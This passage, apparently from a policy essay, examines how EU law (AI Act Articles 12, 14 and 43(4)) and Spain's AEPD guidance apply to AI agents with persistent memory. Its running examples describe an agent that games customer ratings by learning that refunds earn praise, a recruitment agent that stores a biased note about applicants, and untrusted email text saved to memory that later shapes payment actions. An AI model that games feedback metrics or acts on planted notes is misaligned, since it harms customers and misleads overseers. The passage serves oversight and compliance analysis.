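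Light checks have a similar weakness, because a classifier would find nothing to flag in a note such as "guests rate us highly after refunds". Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. For an agent with notes, the format would also need to record which version of the memory was in use.

Some people prefer restricting agents to monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. That is a good argument for doing both, though restrictions are what protect people until someone reads the monitor's alarm.

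### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules that bear on an agent's memory, but the strictest apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and education. An agent that ranks the hotel's job applicants would be high-risk, but the booking agent probably would not. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, so the ordinary rules for AI systems cover them. The booking agent would still have to meet transparency rules because it deals with people.

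The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing late technical standards and slow national preparations. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

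Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article lists what to record for one group of biometric systems, but according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to keep for the others.

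Article 12 does not mention memory, but its purposes seem to require logging memory writes. A provider could claim to comply by logging only the recruitment agent's inputs and rankings. But if the agent has written a note that applicants from one college tend to resign early, a log without that note would not help anyone identify the risk.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. A recruiter who sees the ranking but not the note about the college could reverse a decision, but could not tell which decisions needed reversing.

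### Whether writing notes counts as learning

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one that needs its own assessment.

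Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as a substantial modification. The Act was written mainly with changing models in mind, so it is unclear how this exception applies to an agent with frozen weights and growing notes. At least three readings are possible.

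| Reading | Consequence if the notes change the agent's conduct |
|---|---|
| The notes are input, and the system hasn't changed | No new assessment, so monitoring has to catch any harm |
| Writing notes is continued learning | No new assessment if the provider determined and documented the change in advance |
| The notes change the system, but this isn't learning | A new assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose |

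*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that what official frameworks call memory and learning is just stored text that software feeds back into the prompt as input. It criticises the New South Wales government for describing agents that "adapt continuously through learning", because such wording could trigger fresh certification when "the system has not changed at all".

That is true of the model but not of the system. The Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, covers systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment" and doesn't mention weights. Duan and colleagues' agents learned new tasks with frozen weights, so fixed weights are a poor test of whether a system learns. Unlike *Mind The Gap*, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats changes in behaviour from accumulated memory as a problem for the conformity assessment. The worry about certification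 is still reasonable, because nobody could reassess an agent after every note if it writes 10,000 a week.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), takes a workable middle position. It interprets the exception as covering changes that come from user interactions or feedback, provided that the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also lists new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks, so it doesn't consider only changes to the model. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com supported the series that includes this paper, and companies like these would gain from a broad exception. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents.

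Under this approach, the label "learning" matters less than how precisely the provider describes what it expects. The developer of the refund agent could truthfully have documented that the agent would learn from customer feedback without foreseeing the lesson that refunds earn high ratings. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and a broad enough description would excuse almost anything. A limit on what the agent does would be harder to abuse. A provider could promise that the agent will approve no more than 2% of ineligible refund requests on a fixed set of tests, whatever its notes contain. An examiner could check this by running the agent through the tests with saved copies of its memory.

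CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment to compare with, and that an agent could drift into high-risk work through its own choice of actions, without anyone deploying it for that purpose.

Official guidance doesn't settle how to oversee agent memory. In its answer on agents, the European Commission doesn't mention memory and calls its own thinking "only preliminary at this stage". Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. In June, the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on substantial modification.

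According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, US regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on banks' models in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. The regulators said they would ask for information on the subject later.

### Data protection authorities and memory

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, covers memory in more detail than the AI Act does. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a guide to applying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to agents. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD says operators should keep memory separate for each purpose and each user, set strict time limits, and make sure that people can see, correct and erase what it holds about them. The law firm Pearl Cohen reports that the guide also recommends continuous assessment,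 including "golden testing", which normally means rerunning a fixed set of cases with approved answers.

The AEPD also adopts a "rule of 2", which says that an agent should not, without human oversight, combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. Memory makes this rule easy to break by accident. The booking agent might read a stranger's email on Monday, when it has no access to payments, and save a line from it. On Thursday, it might handle a guest's card details and issue a refund while that line is in its context window. Each session would comply with the rule if judged on its own, so an operator has to treat a note from an untrusted source as untrusted input whenever the agent reads it.

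### Logs against privacy

Keeping more of an agent's memory and logs helps oversight but makes personal data harder to protect. Suppose a guest complains that mould in her room set off her asthma, and later asks the hotel to erase her data. By then the agent may have her message, a summary of it, a lesson about refunds for guests with asthma, log entries for each and several saved versions of the memory. Deleting the message leaves the rest in place, and restoring a version saved before the deletion could bring it back. Ding and colleagues see the same tension in unalterable audit records, which make an agent's decisions easier to trace but personal data harder to erase.

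Erasing personal data and keeping records for oversight conflict less than they first appear to. An operator has to know where someone's data went to erase it, and the records of source and scope that help an investigator also show this. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* similarly says that logs can trace personal data from its source to its use, but only if they are designed to. Article 12 also requires a system to be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but doesn't require every record to be kept that long.

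Logging and data protection requirements still conflict over what logs contain and how long they are kept. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the authority's warning that excessive logs can hold too much data or amount to intrusive monitoring. One compromise is to log a reference number for each entry, keep the text in a separate store, and reapply all past deletions whenever someone restores an old version. After an erasure, an investigator could then see that entry 4,071 affected a refund, but could not read its text. It is unclear whether the lesson about asthma, which has no name attached, must be erased too. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law interact, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear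 guidelines*.

### Whether ordinary logging is enough

Many engineers would say that none of this needs special tools. The aai-institute's guide matches Article 12 to software that development teams already use, such as tools for tracking experiments, versioning datasets and numbering each run. If an agent's notes are text files, version-control software can show which lines changed and when, and can restore any earlier state. A small company would probably do better to start with these tools than to wait for a product made for agent memory.

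This covers writes and versions well, but not reads, because version control doesn't record which notes were in the context window when the agent decided on a refund. The harness has to log that. The guide also suggests monitoring a system after sale by detecting drift, which in practice means watching for measurements that move away from their normal range, but it doesn't specify what to measure. A dashboard that tracked the refund agent's customer ratings would have shown an improvement.
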